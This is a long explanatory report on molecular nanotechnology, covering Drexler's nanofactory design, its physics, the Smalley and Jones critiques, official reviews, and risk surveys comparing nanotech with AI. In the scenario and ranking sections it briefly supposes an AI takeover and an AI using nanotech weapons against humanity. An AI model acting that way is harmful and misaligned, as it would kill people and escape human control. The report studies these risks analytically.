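# Molecular nanotechnology and its role in long-run transformative futures

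## What molecular nanotechnology is, and why its importance is disputed

Molecular nanotechnology (MNT) is the proposed use of nanoscale machines to build a wide range of products by guiding molecules into chosen positions. Nobody has built such a system, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in 1986, and for about two decades many people who study the long-run future counted MNT among the technologies most likely to transform or end human life. Much of that attention has since moved to artificial intelligence. The dispute over MNT's importance is therefore partly about whether the machines are possible and partly about how much they would still matter in a world that also had advanced AI.

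### Atoms, molecules and machines that place them

Ordinary matter consists of atoms, and chemical bonds hold atoms together in molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler suggests picturing atoms as beads and bonds as snaps that can open and close again. An atom is about a ten-thousandth the size of a bacterium, and a bacterium is about a ten-thousandth the size of a mosquito. Distances between atoms are conveniently measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre; neighbouring carbon atoms in a diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. A material's properties depend as much on how its atoms are arranged as on which atoms it contains. Coal and diamond are both largely carbon, but they differ because their carbon atoms bond to one another in different ways.

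Nearly all manufacturing handles atoms in huge numbers at once. A smith hammers hot metal, and a chemist mixes substances and lets the molecules collide. Drexler called this bulk technology and contrasted it with molecular technology, which would control where individual molecules go.

Most nanomaterials now on sale fall on the bulk side of that line. Carbon nanotubes, for example, are a few nanometres wide, but manufacturers grow them in batches rather than using machines to place the atoms. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by an American grant-maker, excludes nanotubes from the category it examines. It also excludes DNA origami, in which strands of DNA fold themselves into designed shapes, and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms to chosen positions on a surface. It excludes all three because none allows programmable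 manufacture of objects large enough to see and handle.

Living cells already contain a machine that joins molecules to order, the ribosome, which builds proteins from genetic instructions. The cell first copies a gene, a stretch of DNA, into a strand of a related molecule, RNA. The ribosome clamps onto the strand and reads it three chemical letters at a time. Each triplet stands for one kind of amino acid, the building block of proteins. Small carrier molecules bring in the amino acids, and only a carrier that matches the triplet fits properly into the ribosome's slot. The ribosome bonds that carrier's amino acid to the end of a growing chain, moves three letters along and repeats. The finished chain folds into a protein, which may be an enzyme, a piece of muscle or a hormone such as insulin. The same ribosome makes a different protein when it is given a different strand of RNA. Drexler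 compares the ribosome to the machine tools of the 1950s, which cut metal under the control of a punched paper tape.

Drexler cites the ribosome as proof that molecular machines can follow a program to build complex molecules, and on that narrow point he is right. But a ribosome works in water, its parts drift in at random until one fits, and it always produces a chain of amino acids. MNT machines would instead use stiff mechanical devices to carry reactive molecules to a chosen spot and press them together. This is called mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. The designs usually use diamondoid, a family of stiff, strongly bonded, diamond-like solids. It is unclear whether evidence from a soft, wet machine carries over to a hard, dry one, and much of the dispute over feasibility is about this question.

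A replicator is a machine, organism or set of factories that can copy itself from available materials. A nanofactory is a proposed machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, in which vast numbers of nanoscale devices make large products. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a later name for roughly the same proposal as MNT. Open Philanthropy distinguishes the two, linking "molecular nanotechnology" with the tiny mobile "assemblers" of Drexler's 1986 book and APM with the factory. It reports that Drexler considers his analysis of the factory the less uncertain of the two. Other writers switch freely between the two ideas, so this report uses MNT for both, except where an author uses APM.

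Drexler has also complained that people misunderstand his proposal. He told Open Philanthropy that it does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, and that "atom by atom" construction is an inaccurate popularisation. In his account, the machines would steer molecules, and ordinary chemical reactions would join them.

### The idea and its changing reputation

Accounts of molecular nanotechnology usually start with a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology in December 1959. Feynman asked how small people could write and build, and he saw nothing in the laws of physics to forbid arranging matter one atom at a time. He had no method for doing this. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler proposed a first step, which was to learn to design proteins and then use them as the parts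 of molecular machines.

An obvious objection was that biochemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler replied in his 1986 book that this is a problem for scientists rather than engineers. Natural proteins did not evolve to fold in ways people find easy to predict, but engineers can choose chains that do.

*Engines of Creation* carried the argument much further, proposing that machines built of protein would make a second, tougher generation of machines, called assemblers, which could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who wrote the foreword, expected this to yield better spacecraft and devices that travel through capillaries to repair cells. He thought nanotechnology might change material life more than metals and electricity had. He also expected it to provide the parts for intelligent machines, perhaps with trillions of tiny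 processors working in parallel. In 1986 nanotechnology looked like a way to build AI, whereas people who worry about MNT today more often expect AI to do the research that produces the nanotechnology.

Drexler used "nanotechnology" and "molecular technology" as synonyms, but others later applied "nanotechnology" to different work. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the United States government's research programme, defines it as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That definition includes new coatings and finer powders, even if no machine positions their molecules. Open Philanthropy notes that the word now often refers to areas of materials science that have little to do with Drexler's proposal. The proposal also met strong criticism, especially from the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley. In 2015, Open Philanthropy found that atomically precise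 manufacturing (APM) received little explicit attention in universities, although fields that might contribute to it were active.

MNT kept its standing for longer among people who study existential risks, which are risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) names both nanotech systems and machine intelligence as radically transforming technologies on which humanity's survival may depend. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), lists advanced nanotechnology among the gravest dangers of the century, alongside nuclear war and general AI.

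### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a four-day conference on catastrophic risks. *Conference* (2008), the Oxford Martin School's notice of the event, describes an audience from many disciplines and topics from supernovae to nuclear terrorism. Ronald Bailey covered the talks for Reason in *The End of Humanity*. He heard Eliezer Yudkowsky warn of an AI that rewrites and improves itself, and Michael Treder and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, describe desktop factories that could make weapons as easily as water filters. Treder and Phoenix wanted research done before such factories arrived, which Bailey puts within the next couple of decades.

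In an informal questionnaire, participants at the conference gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median answer to each question but not the number of respondents.

| Cause of deaths before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
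| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Nanotech weapons and superintelligent AI have the same median estimate for extinction, the highest of any risk in the survey. For smaller catastrophes, the estimates for weapons are well above those for AI. The median for extinction through a nanotech accident, which would include an accidental outbreak of the self-copying machines known as grey goo, is a tenth of the median for weapons, so respondents feared deliberate use far more than accidents. For AI, the median chance of a billion deaths equals the median chance of extinction.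 This loosely suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone, while a war with nanotech weapons might not, though the medians of two separate questions need not describe any one person's view.

The survey is a poor measure of risk, and its organisers acknowledged its problems. They left out blank answers, which would have raised the medians if some of those blanks meant zero. They also warned of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge something likely because examples come easily to mind, and of unpacking bias, which makes a danger seem larger when it is split into named parts. In a blog post just after the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), Sandberg, one of the two organisers, added that simply asking people for likelihoods invites them to confuse probability with concern.

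*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) also points out that averaging many opinions helps only if the opinions are independent, and people who fill in a form at a conference have usually been talking to each other. It rates polls of this kind as medium for rigour and low for their handling of uncertainty. The talks may also have influenced the answers, although nuclear weapons and pandemics were on the programme too and received lower estimates for extinction. A more serious problem is that the nanotech rows combine the chance that anybody builds the weapons this century with the chance that the weapons then kill everyone, so someone who thought MNT impossible could give the same small number as someone who thought it manageable.

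The survey records the opinions, in 2008, of a roomful of people with a professional or serious amateur interest in catastrophe. They rated nanotech weapons as dangerous as superintelligent AI and more dangerous than engineered disease.

### How the ranking changed

That opinion is hard to find after about 2010. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human interests, at about 1 in 10 over the next century. He did not list nanotechnology separately but included it in "other anthropogenic risks", a group to which he gave a combined chance of 1 in 50. In *gavintaylor's shortform*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum compared that figure with the 2008 survey and asked what had happened, having seen very little discussion of nanotechnology as an existential risk since 2018.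 The two sources are not strictly comparable, because one is a poll and the other a single author's judgement, and Ord's "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction. But the wider definition ought to raise his estimate, and his figure for nanotechnology is still less than 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for nanotechnology weapons alone in the 2008 survey.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores predictions by volunteers, gave even lower estimates. Tamay (2021), in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post with later updates, gives their combined figures for an event that leads to the death of at least 95 per cent of humanity. In September 2023, they put the chance of such an event by 2100 at 0.01 per cent for nanotechnology and 3.39 per cent for AI. Fifteen months earlier, the figures had been 0.06 and 1.56 per cent. One reader of the post noted a joke on the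 site that forecasters should always bet against extinction, since nobody would be around to collect on the other bet. That incentive would lower every estimate, though, so it does little to explain why the AI figure is a few hundred times the nanotechnology figure.

In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that might do the most good, lists work on APM as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. The organisation thinks that wide access to the technology could put weapons as destructive as nuclear arms within many people's reach, and that states might develop new ones. It also thinks that APM might lower other risks, for instance through better medicine in a pandemic, and it does not claim to know whether developing the technology would be good or bad overall. The low rating is largely due to timing and to doubt about what anyone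 could usefully do. Little money is going into APM, and warning signs would very likely appear before it arrived. The profile relies for dates on Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, who guessed in 2022 that advanced nanotechnology had a 4–5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 and a 20–70 per cent chance of being possible at all. Snodin called the first guess unstable.

80,000 Hours also observes in that profile that automated research might bring APM much sooner, but would transform the world in its own right and might make preparations made now irrelevant. By this argument, a person can accept everything Drexler wrote about the machines and still conclude that AI deserves more attention.

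The change in ranking is weak evidence about nanotechnology itself. Beard and his co-authors found that every estimate of AI risk in their review also rested at least partly on subjective opinion, so better measurement does not explain why AI overtook nanotechnology. Some of the change may also come from how forecasters classify risks. If an AI used nanotech weapons against humanity, most forecasters would presumably count the deaths under AI, and the estimate for nanotechnology would stay near zero however much the AI had relied on it.

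### Four things that "central" can mean

"MNT is central to this outcome" can mean any of four things, and people who argue about it are often defending different claims.

The strongest claim is that the outcome requires MNT, which a single workable substitute would refute. Another claim is that MNT is sufficient, so that once nanofactories exist, the outcome follows without a second breakthrough. Treder described such a path in a 2008 talk, in which cheap fabrication eliminates most jobs, society breaks down, and a charismatic figure makes himself dictator, all without help from a superintelligent machine. This kind of claim can be true even if there are other ways for a dictator to gain power.

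A more modest claim is that MNT would bring about sooner an outcome that would come anyway, which can matter a great deal if people need the extra years to prepare. The last claim is that MNT determines which state, company or machine ends up in control, even though the outcome and its date may be the same without it.

A simple way to tell these claims apart is to remove MNT from a scenario, hold everything else fixed and see whether the outcome still occurs. If it doesn't, the outcome needed MNT. If it does, one can ask how much later it arrives and to whose advantage. To test whether MNT is enough by itself, one can instead keep the nanofactories and remove the advanced AI. The first test removes only the machinery that positions molecules mechanically to make a wide range of products. Conventional computer chips, ordinary robots, engineered microbes and designed proteins all stay, because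 removing them too would make MNT look indispensable by definition.

This test applies to each of the seven scenarios discussed below: runaway replicators, rivalry between states with nanofactories, AI takeover with nanotechnology, AI takeover without it, industrial growth by robots that build robots, minds that run on computers, and the settlement of space. As a smaller example, one of the dangers on 80,000 Hours' list is that APM would yield more powerful computers and so increase the risk from AI. Without APM, chipmakers would still improve their processors by other means and companies would still build larger data centres. The risk from AI therefore doesn't depend on APM, though APM could still affect how soon it grows, and perhaps who owns the fastest machines. If MNT turns out to be physically impossible, only the version of each scenario without it can happen.

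## The desktop nanofactory: the design and the physical objections

The factory the scenarios assume exists only as a set of calculations. Drexler worked them out in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), supervised by Marvin Minsky, and then at greater length in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). In *Engines of Creation* he had tried to sketch the outer limits of what machines might one day make. *Nanosystems* covers a narrower range of machines and materials, and Drexler meant it to meet a stricter standard of proof. Seven of its chapters cover the physics of very small machines, six cover components and complete systems, and two cover possible routes there from existing technology.

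### From feedstock to finished product

The book's main example is a desktop machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, write that it would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of product, about 20 centimetres across, in about an hour.

In the design, the factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules as raw material and first extracts the ones it needs. A wheel set into the factory wall has pockets around its rim, each shaped to hold one kind of molecule, much as an enzyme holds the substance it acts on. A molecule drifts into a pocket on the wet side, the wheel turns, and a rod pushes the molecule out on the dry side. A pocket occasionally picks up the wrong molecule, so the design uses several wheels in succession, each removing most of the impurities that got past the one before.

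A molecule that is stable in solution is usually too unreactive to bond where it is pressed, so further machinery attaches it to a tool and converts it into a more reactive form. Conveyor belts carry the loaded tools to the assembly site, where each tool brings its molecular fragment to a chosen spot on the workpiece. A bond forms, and the tool withdraws and returns for reloading. This step is called mechanosynthesis, and the rest of the factory either supplies it or uses its products.

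Assembly has to happen in a vacuum or some other inert space, because a fragment reactive enough to bond on contact would also bond to any stray molecule it met. An early dispute shows why the design depends on this. In 1990 the science journalist Simson Garfinkel collected objections from MIT chemists in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, which the magazine Whole Earth Review printed with Drexler's answers. One chemist, Rick Danheiser, had noticed that Drexler's plans for a mechanical computer contained a structure resembling cyclobutadiene, a strained ring of four carbon atoms that begins to react at only 25 degrees above absolute zero. Drexler replied that cyclobutadiene reacts with other cyclobutadiene molecules, and that in a machine each ring would be fixed in place and would never meet another. According to Drexler, Danheiser accepted this when they spoke. Garfinkel kept treating the ring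 as if it fell apart by itself, which is a different kind of instability. Drexler therefore had the better argument on the chemistry, but his answer means the whole design needs a workspace that no stray molecule ever enters.

*Nanosystems* describes two kinds of machine for assembly. Mills use belts and rollers to repeat one operation, and they make the standard parts that a product needs in huge numbers. Manipulators are programmable arms, which are slower but more flexible. The arm Drexler drew in most detail is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and Freitas and Merkle count about 4 million atoms and 49 parts in it, excluding the base.

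No such arm could build a large object alone. Chris Phoenix calculates in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that one device working at a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram. The factory has vast numbers of devices working at once and combines their output in stages. Mills make blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and one micrometre across (a micrometre is a thousand nanometres). Arms join the blocks into larger blocks, larger arms join those, and so on through ten stages until the product is finished. Engineers call this convergent assembly. Drexler illustrates it with a car made from a thousand pieces, each made from a thousand smaller pieces, with only ten such levels between the car and its molecules.

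### How fast, how accurate, how hot

The opening page of *Nanosystems* lists what such systems should achieve. Open Philanthropy reproduces the list but says it does not fully understand it. Each device would perform more than a million bond-making operations a second. A factory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and production systems could double their stock in the same time. The desktop example, which makes its own mass in about an hour, is well within both limits.

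Drexler calculates that a mature system would fail in about one operation in 10¹⁵. Such a low error rate matters because even a tiny part contains many atoms. A diamond block one micrometre across has about 176 billion. If each atom takes one operation, an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ spoils about one block in 6,000, and the factory can inspect and discard those. An error rate of 10⁻⁸ would leave well over a thousand mistakes in every block.

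Very small products can tolerate higher error rates. The simplest self-contained device in *Nanosystems* has about 20 million atoms, and Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate an error rate of 10⁻⁸. On the same assumption of one operation per atom, roughly one device in five would then contain an error. So a crude first generation of machines might work at an accuracy too low for a desktop factory. In a 1991 account for general readers, Drexler wrote that large products might have "just a few atoms out of place". At the error rate he gave there, one in 10¹², a speck a few micrometres across would have that few errors, but a kilogram of carbon would have about 50 trillion, spread very thinly.

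A nanofactory's energy use is harder to estimate. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, Open Philanthropy's notes of an interview, Drexler suggests that it might be five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum for the chemistry, though the figure has a question mark after it in the notes. Freitas and Merkle make a rough estimate for a different machine, a microscopic assembler. They assume that it wastes as much energy forming each bond as the bond contains, which comes to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom. That is about 15 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of diamond, close to what a smelter uses to make a kilogram of aluminium.

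This is unremarkable by industrial standards, but a one-kilogram machine that worked for an hour at that rate would have to get rid of 15 kilowatts of heat, as much as half a dozen electric kettles produce. *Nanosystems* claims that coolant flowing through finely branching channels could remove 100 kilowatts from a single cubic centimetre. If that is even roughly right, the factory would not overheat, but the design would depend on its cooling system.

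### Why small machines cycle faster

The promised output follows from a simple scaling law, though it looks implausible beside ordinary machinery such as lathes, which don't make their own weight in parts every hour. If the tip of an arm of length L moves at speed v, it travels about L in each cycle, so the arm completes about v/L cycles a second. If v stays the same as the arm shrinks, the frequency rises as 1/L.

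The speed v can stay the same as the arm shrinks because the stress inside the arm depends on v² and the density of the material, not on size. The force needed to accelerate the arm is proportional to its mass, which scales as L³, times its acceleration, which scales as v²/L, so the force scales as L²v². The arm's cross-section, which bears the force, scales as L², so the length cancels when force is divided by area. An arm a metre long with a tip speed of a metre a second cycles about once a second. At the same speed, an arm 100 nanometres long would cycle ten million times a second under no greater stress.

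If every arm, whatever its size, adds a piece in fixed proportion to its own mass on each cycle, output per kilogram of machinery rises with frequency. Drexler used this argument in his 2003 debate with the chemist Richard Smalley. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he says that shrinking moving parts a millionfold multiplies both their frequency and their productivity per unit of mass by a million.

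The book's example needs far less than the full benefit. At a million operations a second, the tip of Drexler's arm would move at only about 10 centimetres a second. With its supporting structure, the arm has about ten million atoms, so it could process its own mass in ten seconds. Building a kilogram of diamond in an hour would take about 14 thousand trillion such arms, with a total mass of less than three grams. The rest of the factory's one kilogram is available for sorting, transport, cooling, larger arms and casing. Convergent assembly also adds little time. The larger stages run more slowly in proportion to their size, so the last few take up most of the hour.

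However, shrinking machines increases friction, because small machines have far more sliding surface for their volume. If drag on each square metre of that surface depends only on speed, friction in a given volume of machinery also rises as 1/L. The slow tip speed helps a great deal, because this kind of drag generates heat in proportion to the square of the speed. Still, the scaling that makes the factory productive also magnifies the effect of any error in estimating friction.

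### Thermal motion and the need for stiffness

Heat causes another problem, which MIT chemists raised in 1990. Robert Silby told Garfinkel that molecules "are not rigid - they vibrate, they have bending motions", and that they would not behave like the parts in Drexler's drawings. Drexler answered that everything vibrates and bends and that machines work anyway, but he agreed that thermal vibration is a crucial issue in any design at this scale.

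The size of the problem can be calculated by treating the arm as a spring. Physicists describe a spring by its stiffness, k_s, the force needed to push it aside by a given distance. A spring displaced by x stores energy ½k_s·x². At temperature T, random thermal motion gives each direction of movement an average stored energy of ½k_B·T, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Setting the two equal gives

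σ² = k_B·T / k_s

where σ is the typical distance by which the tip strays from its intended position. Take a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and a temperature of 300 kelvin, about that of a warm room. Then k_B·T is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules, σ² is 4.14 × 10⁻²² square metres, and σ is about 0.02 nanometres. That is around an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond.

In a machine that places trillions of fragments, the tip will occasionally stray much further than its typical error, so a typical error that seems comfortably small is not enough. If a fragment bonds in the wrong place whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off in a given direction, the chance of that happening depends very steeply on stiffness.

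| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical error, σ (nanometres) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nanometres off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | about 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 0.020 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 | about 4 in a trillion |
| 27 | 0.012 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

A less than threefold increase in stiffness cuts the arm's error rate from one that would ruin every block to the one *Nanosystems* projects. This is why Drexler made his arms short and thick and chose diamondoid. A solid diamond rod with the outer dimensions of his arm would have a tip stiffness of about 120 newtons per metre. His arm would be less stiff because it is full of shafts and joints. The same rod made of protein, which is a few hundred times less stiff than diamond, would fall below 1 newton per metre. The ribosome works with floppy parts because it relies on random motion rather than stiffness.

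The formula shows that room-temperature vibration does not by itself rule out placing atoms mechanically, if the arm is as stiff as the drawings imply. The reaction at the tip might still not go as intended.

### Smalley's fat and sticky fingers

Smalley attacked that last step. He had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and was the most prominent scientist to reject Drexler's ideas in public. In September 2001, Scientific American published articles by both men. Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* predicted that tiny robots would revolutionize manufacturing. Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle print this conclusion beside a remark he had made eleven months earlier, that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

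His first reason was the "fat fingers" problem. When a bond forms, the atoms around it also shift, so full control over a reaction requires controlling perhaps a dozen atoms at once, each with its own manipulator. Because manipulators are themselves made of atoms, that many won't fit into a space a nanometre across. His second reason was the "sticky fingers" problem. An atom that bonds to the manipulator may not come off, or may come off in the wrong place. Garfinkel had made a similar point in 1990, writing that a robot arm could easily pick up a lone atom but might not have the energy to get rid of it.

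Drexler and several colleagues replied in 2001, and he and Smalley then exchanged open letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003. Drexler answered the fat-fingers objection by saying that his design has no such fingers, because a single tool holds a single fragment by a chemical bond and the atoms of the solid workpiece already hold one another in place. The machine controls where the fragment arrives and from which direction, and ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction.

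This reply succeeds against Smalley's picture of a dozen grippers crowding around one site. The tool must still be slim enough to reach the site, so a factory will be unable to make some structures, but that falls far short of proving that it can make nothing. Smalley's picture also had some basis in Drexler's own writing. Drexler complained in 2015 that Smalley had criticised devices of "impossibly strong universality", but a section heading in *Engines of Creation* had used the phrase "universal assembler", so readers could reasonably have expected something close to universality.

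Differences in bond strength can solve the sticky fingers problem. A fragment will move from tool to workpiece if it bonds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. For instance, a tool that holds a piece of carbon through a germanium atom has a weaker grip than a diamond surface would, because carbon bonds less strongly to germanium than to carbon. The odds of finding a fragment in the wrong state fall exponentially with the energy gap between the two states. By a simple estimate, odds of one in 10¹⁵ require a gap of about 35 times k_B·T, or roughly a quarter of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. Gaps of this size are common in chemistry, so stickiness is not a general barrier.

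It remains a possible barrier for any particular reaction. The tool might pull an atom off the surface, the fragment might bond to a neighbouring site, or the surface might rearrange. Drexler told Garfinkel that a limited set of tools would be enough, because many simple steps can build a complex product. Garfinkel replied that this restates the question, and that in living things nearly every fragment has a protein designed for it alone. Both had a point, since diamond is far more repetitive than a cell and so should need fewer tools, but nobody in 1990 or 2003 could produce a complete set, with every reaction checked and a way to reload every tool.

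In the 2003 letters Drexler also cited enzymes and ribosomes, which bring molecules together and release the product without the fingers Smalley had described. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and life in water has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If the nanobots contained enzymes, they would have the same limits, and if they didn't, Drexler should explain what replaced them. Drexler answered that nanofactories would contain no enzymes, only computers, conveyors and positioning devices. Smalley thought this settled the argument in his favour, because in his view pushing two molecules together along a few directions could not make them react as intended.

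This was the weakest part of Drexler's case. The ribosome's success in water doesn't show that a dry machine could build diamond. Once Drexler had given up the enzymes, he had only calculations to support the claim that it could. Smalley never showed that the calculations were wrong. None of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible.

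The objection to "self-replicating nanobots" also does not apply directly to a desktop factory, because no part of the factory has to move around freely or carry the means to copy itself. *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, a summary by the Foresight Institute, which promotes the idea, cites a 2004 paper in which Phoenix and Drexler stress the advantages of such factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. The factory would still have to perform the chemistry that Smalley doubted.

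### Jones and the lessons of biology

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield when Open Philanthropy interviewed him, was a more patient critic. He works on soft materials and agrees with Drexler that the cell proves sophisticated nanotechnology is possible. In 2005 he listed six challenges on his blog, Soft Machines, along with research that might answer each one.

His first objection was that the parts might not keep their shape. Designers had drawn their gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and none is badly strained. But a cube of diamond two nanometres wide has roughly a quarter of its atoms on the surface, and surface atoms often rearrange themselves in ways that simple models don't predict. Small diamond particles, for example, may develop a surface layer that resembles graphite, and a gear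 whose teeth did this would jam.

Jones also asked whether thermal motion would upset a whole mechanism with close tolerances, a harder question than whether one arm can hold its tip steady. His next objection concerned friction. *Nanosystems* projects electric motors that convert 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, or a gigawatt per cubic centimetre, which is ten thousand times the heat that the book's cooling system could remove from the same volume. Drexler does not propose to fill a factory with motors running at full power, but a loss of one part in a thousand at that density would still overwhelm the cooling around it, so the design depends on how well the book estimates small losses. Separately, Jones thought the proposed motor relied on electrical behaviour that nobody had examined closely enough at such a scale.

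The next objection is that a sealed, perfectly clean workspace must still take in raw material and let out products, and each opening could let in contaminants. Garfinkel had asked in 1990 why small reactive molecules never seemed to get into Drexler's machines and jam them. The proposed solution is the cascade of sorting wheels, but the wheels must keep working for as long as the factory does. Last, Jones asked how anyone would make the first hard machine without already having one.

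*Nanosystems* discusses most of these subjects, some for a whole chapter. Jones and Drexler disagree about whether estimates from simplified models would survive detailed simulation and experiment. Jones returned to the list two decades later in *The slow road to digital matter* and judged that researchers had made little progress on it. He doesn't accept enthusiasts' common explanation that a hostile American scientific establishment blocked the work. He points out that young scientists make their names by proving Nobel laureates wrong, and that nobody in America could have stopped China from trying.

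Jones has since put more weight on a conceptual objection, that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology when he took the cell as proof that molecular machines can exist and then designed them like a car factory. Inside a cell, water molecules constantly jostle everything (Brownian motion), and surfaces attract each other strongly. Water is so thick at this scale that inertia hardly matters, and anything that stops pushing stops moving almost at once. Living things exploit these conditions. Their components fold and assemble themselves as they are knocked about, and their motors work by changing shape. The approaches that have got furthest, including the fatty particles that deliver messenger RNA in Covid vaccines, follow the same principles.

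How much this weakens the desktop design depends on the stage being considered. The finished factory works in a vacuum, where there is no water to slow or jostle its parts. Thermal vibration and surface attraction remain, but *Nanosystems* includes both in its calculations. The absence of diamond gears in nature is weak evidence against the design, because evolution has only worked with what a wet cell can make and reproduce.

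The objection is much stronger against the route to that factory. Drexler's own plan starts in water, with a device rather like a 3D printer made of large biological molecules. It would uncover chosen sites on a surface and let building blocks drift in and attach. Nothing would grip or release a molecule, so Smalley's argument about fingers would not apply, but the parts would be too floppy to position small molecules, and the printer would be accurate only to about a nanometre. Successive generations of devices would then become stiffer and drier until they resembled the factory in the book. Drexler admitted in 2015 that he had not written much about the change from wet to dry. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how to make this transition, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds.

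### The 2006 review

Official bodies have looked at the question only briefly. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that the report covered the subject in two pages. Those pages relied on the Smalley correspondence, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and one chemist's opinion, and seemed to address the 1986 assemblers rather than the factory.

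The US Congress directed the National Research Council, the working arm of the national academies, to assess the feasibility of molecular manufacturing as part of a review of federal nanotechnology research. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers the question in four pages. According to Open Philanthropy's account, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but declined to rely on them. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems might eventually carry out, or their error rates, speed and thermodynamic efficiency.

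Those are the quantities that make the factory interesting. The committee found them hard to assess partly because so few of the underlying ideas had been demonstrated in a laboratory, and partly because *Nanosystems* analyzes machines that don't exist and can't be built soon. Scientists normally study what exists, and engineers normally design what they can build fairly soon. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect with the abstract models, which is a sensible response to a theory that nobody has refuted or tested.

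Both sides have quoted the review as support. It undercuts both the claim that science has shown the idea to be impossible and the use of "a kilogram an hour" as an established engineering figure. Twenty years later there are better simulations and some relevant experiments, but no one has measured a production rate or efficiency for anything resembling a nanofactory.

### Possible, buildable and cheap

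People who argue about molecular nanotechnology often conflate three claims, each with different evidence: that it breaks no physical law, that somebody could build it, and that its products would be cheap.

The first claim is fairly well supported, at least for a limited range of stiff materials. The scaling law and the thermal calculation are textbook physics, and the best-known impossibility argument failed. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham who calls himself a sceptic, told an interviewer that he objected to the idea that this could be done with every material, which Drexler doesn't claim either.

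He defends the second claim with a method he calls exploratory engineering. The designer keeps to established science, leaves wide margins where knowledge is uncertain, and asks what would work if someone had the tools to make it. He compares this with the work of the British Interplanetary Society, whose members correctly argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the moon, decades before anyone could build such a rocket.

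Garfinkel objected that whenever a critic shows that a particular arrangement of atoms won't hold together, the designer can propose another, so no single failure counts against the programme. That flexibility is normal in engineering and makes the general claim more likely to be true, but it also makes the claim very hard to test on paper. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing* (2013), Drexler says that computer models of stiff structures show that factory-style systems can do this kind of manufacturing. Modelling a finished machine doesn't establish whether a sequence of buildable devices leads to it from today's laboratories, and Jones's doubts on this point have not been answered. In the introduction to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, even Phoenix, a sympathetic author, describes earlier theoretical work as incomplete and fragmentary. Drexler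 thought in 2015 that a well-organised programme might produce nanofactories within ten years, though he did not expect this to happen. Ten years later, Jones described the vision as largely unrealised.

A working nanofactory might still be expensive. Concorde flew passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, but supersonic travel never became cheap. The argument that MNT would be different relies on the factory's ability to make more factories. If each factory produces its own mass every hour and lasts for a thousand hours, making a kilogram of product uses up only a gram of factory, and the product's price falls towards the cost of raw material, energy and design. The raw materials are common and the energy needed is comparable to that for smelting metal, so the price could be very low.

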